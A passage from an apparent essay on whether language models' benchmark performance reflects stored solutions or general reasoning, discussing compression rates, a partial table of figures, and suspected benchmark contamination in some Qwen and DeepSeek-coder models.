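| 20% | 80% | 11% |
| 10% | 90% | 35% |
| 5% | 95% | 60% |

The last column rises along a curve, and its logarithm is nearly proportional to the missing share. So a library could produce a straight line on simple questions and a curve much like that of Xuyang and colleagues on harder ones. The theory also explains why the text has to match the task, since different texts require different skills. A general reasoner might produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't favour either explanation.

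Bits per character can also be a poor measure of the kind of ability that matters most here. Sums make up so little of ordinary text that two models could compress it almost equally well but differ greatly at arithmetic.

Models that do much better than their compression predicts would be the most informative. In Huang and colleagues' comparison, the clearest examples were three Qwen models in mathematics and the DeepSeek-coder models in programming. A statistical test suggested that the Qwen models had trained on benchmark problems, so the researchers left them out of the mathematics fit. They suspected that private practice data had helped DeepSeek-coder, but couldn't check. If they were right, both groups had stored more specific solutions.
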